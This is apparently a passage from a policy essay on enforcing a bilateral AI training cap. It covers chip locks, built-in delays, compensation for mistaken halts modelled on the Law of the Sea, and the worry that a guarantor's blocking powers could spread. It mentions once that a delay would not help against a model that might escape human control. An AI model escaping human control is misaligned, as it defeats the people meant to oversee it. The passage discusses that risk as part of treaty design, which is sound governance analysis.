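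Another option is to let A go ahead, but only after a delay. A ruleset-based agreement builds in a delay because a state that wants to leave must first make unrestricted chips, which gives the others time to react. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could also spread out chip production so that no state or bloc could make chips alone. The voluntary locks that Petrie and colleagues describe would also give the others early warning if A had not renewed its lock well before it was due to expire.

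A and B could build a delay into the cap. If A announced that it wanted to exceed the cap, both states' chips would unlock 90 days later. If B needed 30 days to prepare its own run, A would gain no head start from leaving, and B would have two months to change A's mind. This would work well for a cap meant to preserve the balance of power, but it would not help against a model that might escape human control.

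Compensation could make mistaken blocks easier to accept. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea offers a precedent. A warship may board a foreign merchant ship on certain suspicions, such as piracy, but the merchant ship is entitled to compensation for any loss if the suspicion proves unfounded and it did nothing to justify it. A and B could adopt the same condition, so that A would receive nothing if it had caused the suspicion by switching off its records.

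In the earlier false-alarm example, mistaken halts cost $144 million a year. If A and B paid for them equally through a common fund, each would contribute $72 million. The total loss would be the same, so W would not change, but a state that expected to suffer most of the mistaken halts would have less reason to refuse the treaty. Both states would also have a financial reason to improve the detector.

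Alternatively, B could pay for any mistaken halt it requested. B would then make fewer false accusations, but it might also keep quiet about weak evidence of a serious danger. If the two were racing, B might be willing to pay $144,000 to delay A's project for three days, and to do so repeatedly. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, and a treaty could limit halts in the same way.

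### Temporary powers and disputed harms

The main objection to a mixed treaty is that the guarantor's powers to block would spread. A temporary power may become permanent because its supporters can credit it for every year that nothing goes wrong, and nobody can easily prove it was unnecessary. Scher and colleagues want their restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They leave the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions open to debate.

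The comparison of expected losses could even encourage the spread. Suppose A's customs system later moves to chips that the guarantor already controls because of the training cap. A and B have already paid for that control, and their officials may feel that they have already accepted the risk of abuse. If they leave out both the cost of control and the risk of abuse, the expected loss from blocking tariffs falls from $36 million to $11 million. Blocking then seems better than remedies, which have an expected loss of $15 million, although the tariff promise is no more important than before. But the officials are wrong to treat the risk of abuse as fixed, because each new use makes the guarantor more powerful and more tempting to capture.

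A and B will also disagree about which breaches are irreversible. If A breaks a promise not to subsidise its AI companies and they drive B's out of business, B may call the loss permanent and demand that the guarantor block such breaches in future, while A insists that money is enough. Scher and colleagues do not know where the point of no return lies even in developing superintelligence, so their draft prohibits any activity that materially advances towards it. That caution is reasonable, but it also bans many acts that states could still reverse.

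The objection is strong against a guarantor that decides for itself what to block. A and B could largely answer it by listing in the treaty the few acts the guarantor may block, in terms that a machine can check, and requiring a formal amendment to add another. For anything else, the guarantor could impose a short halt at most and then rely on remedies. Shavell gives a reason to prefer remedies for ordinary breaches, which is that the harm an act causes is useful evidence when the authorities do not know how dangerous the act is. For a new kind of catastrophe, though, that evidence would come too late, and an amendment allowing the guarantor to block the act might also come too late.
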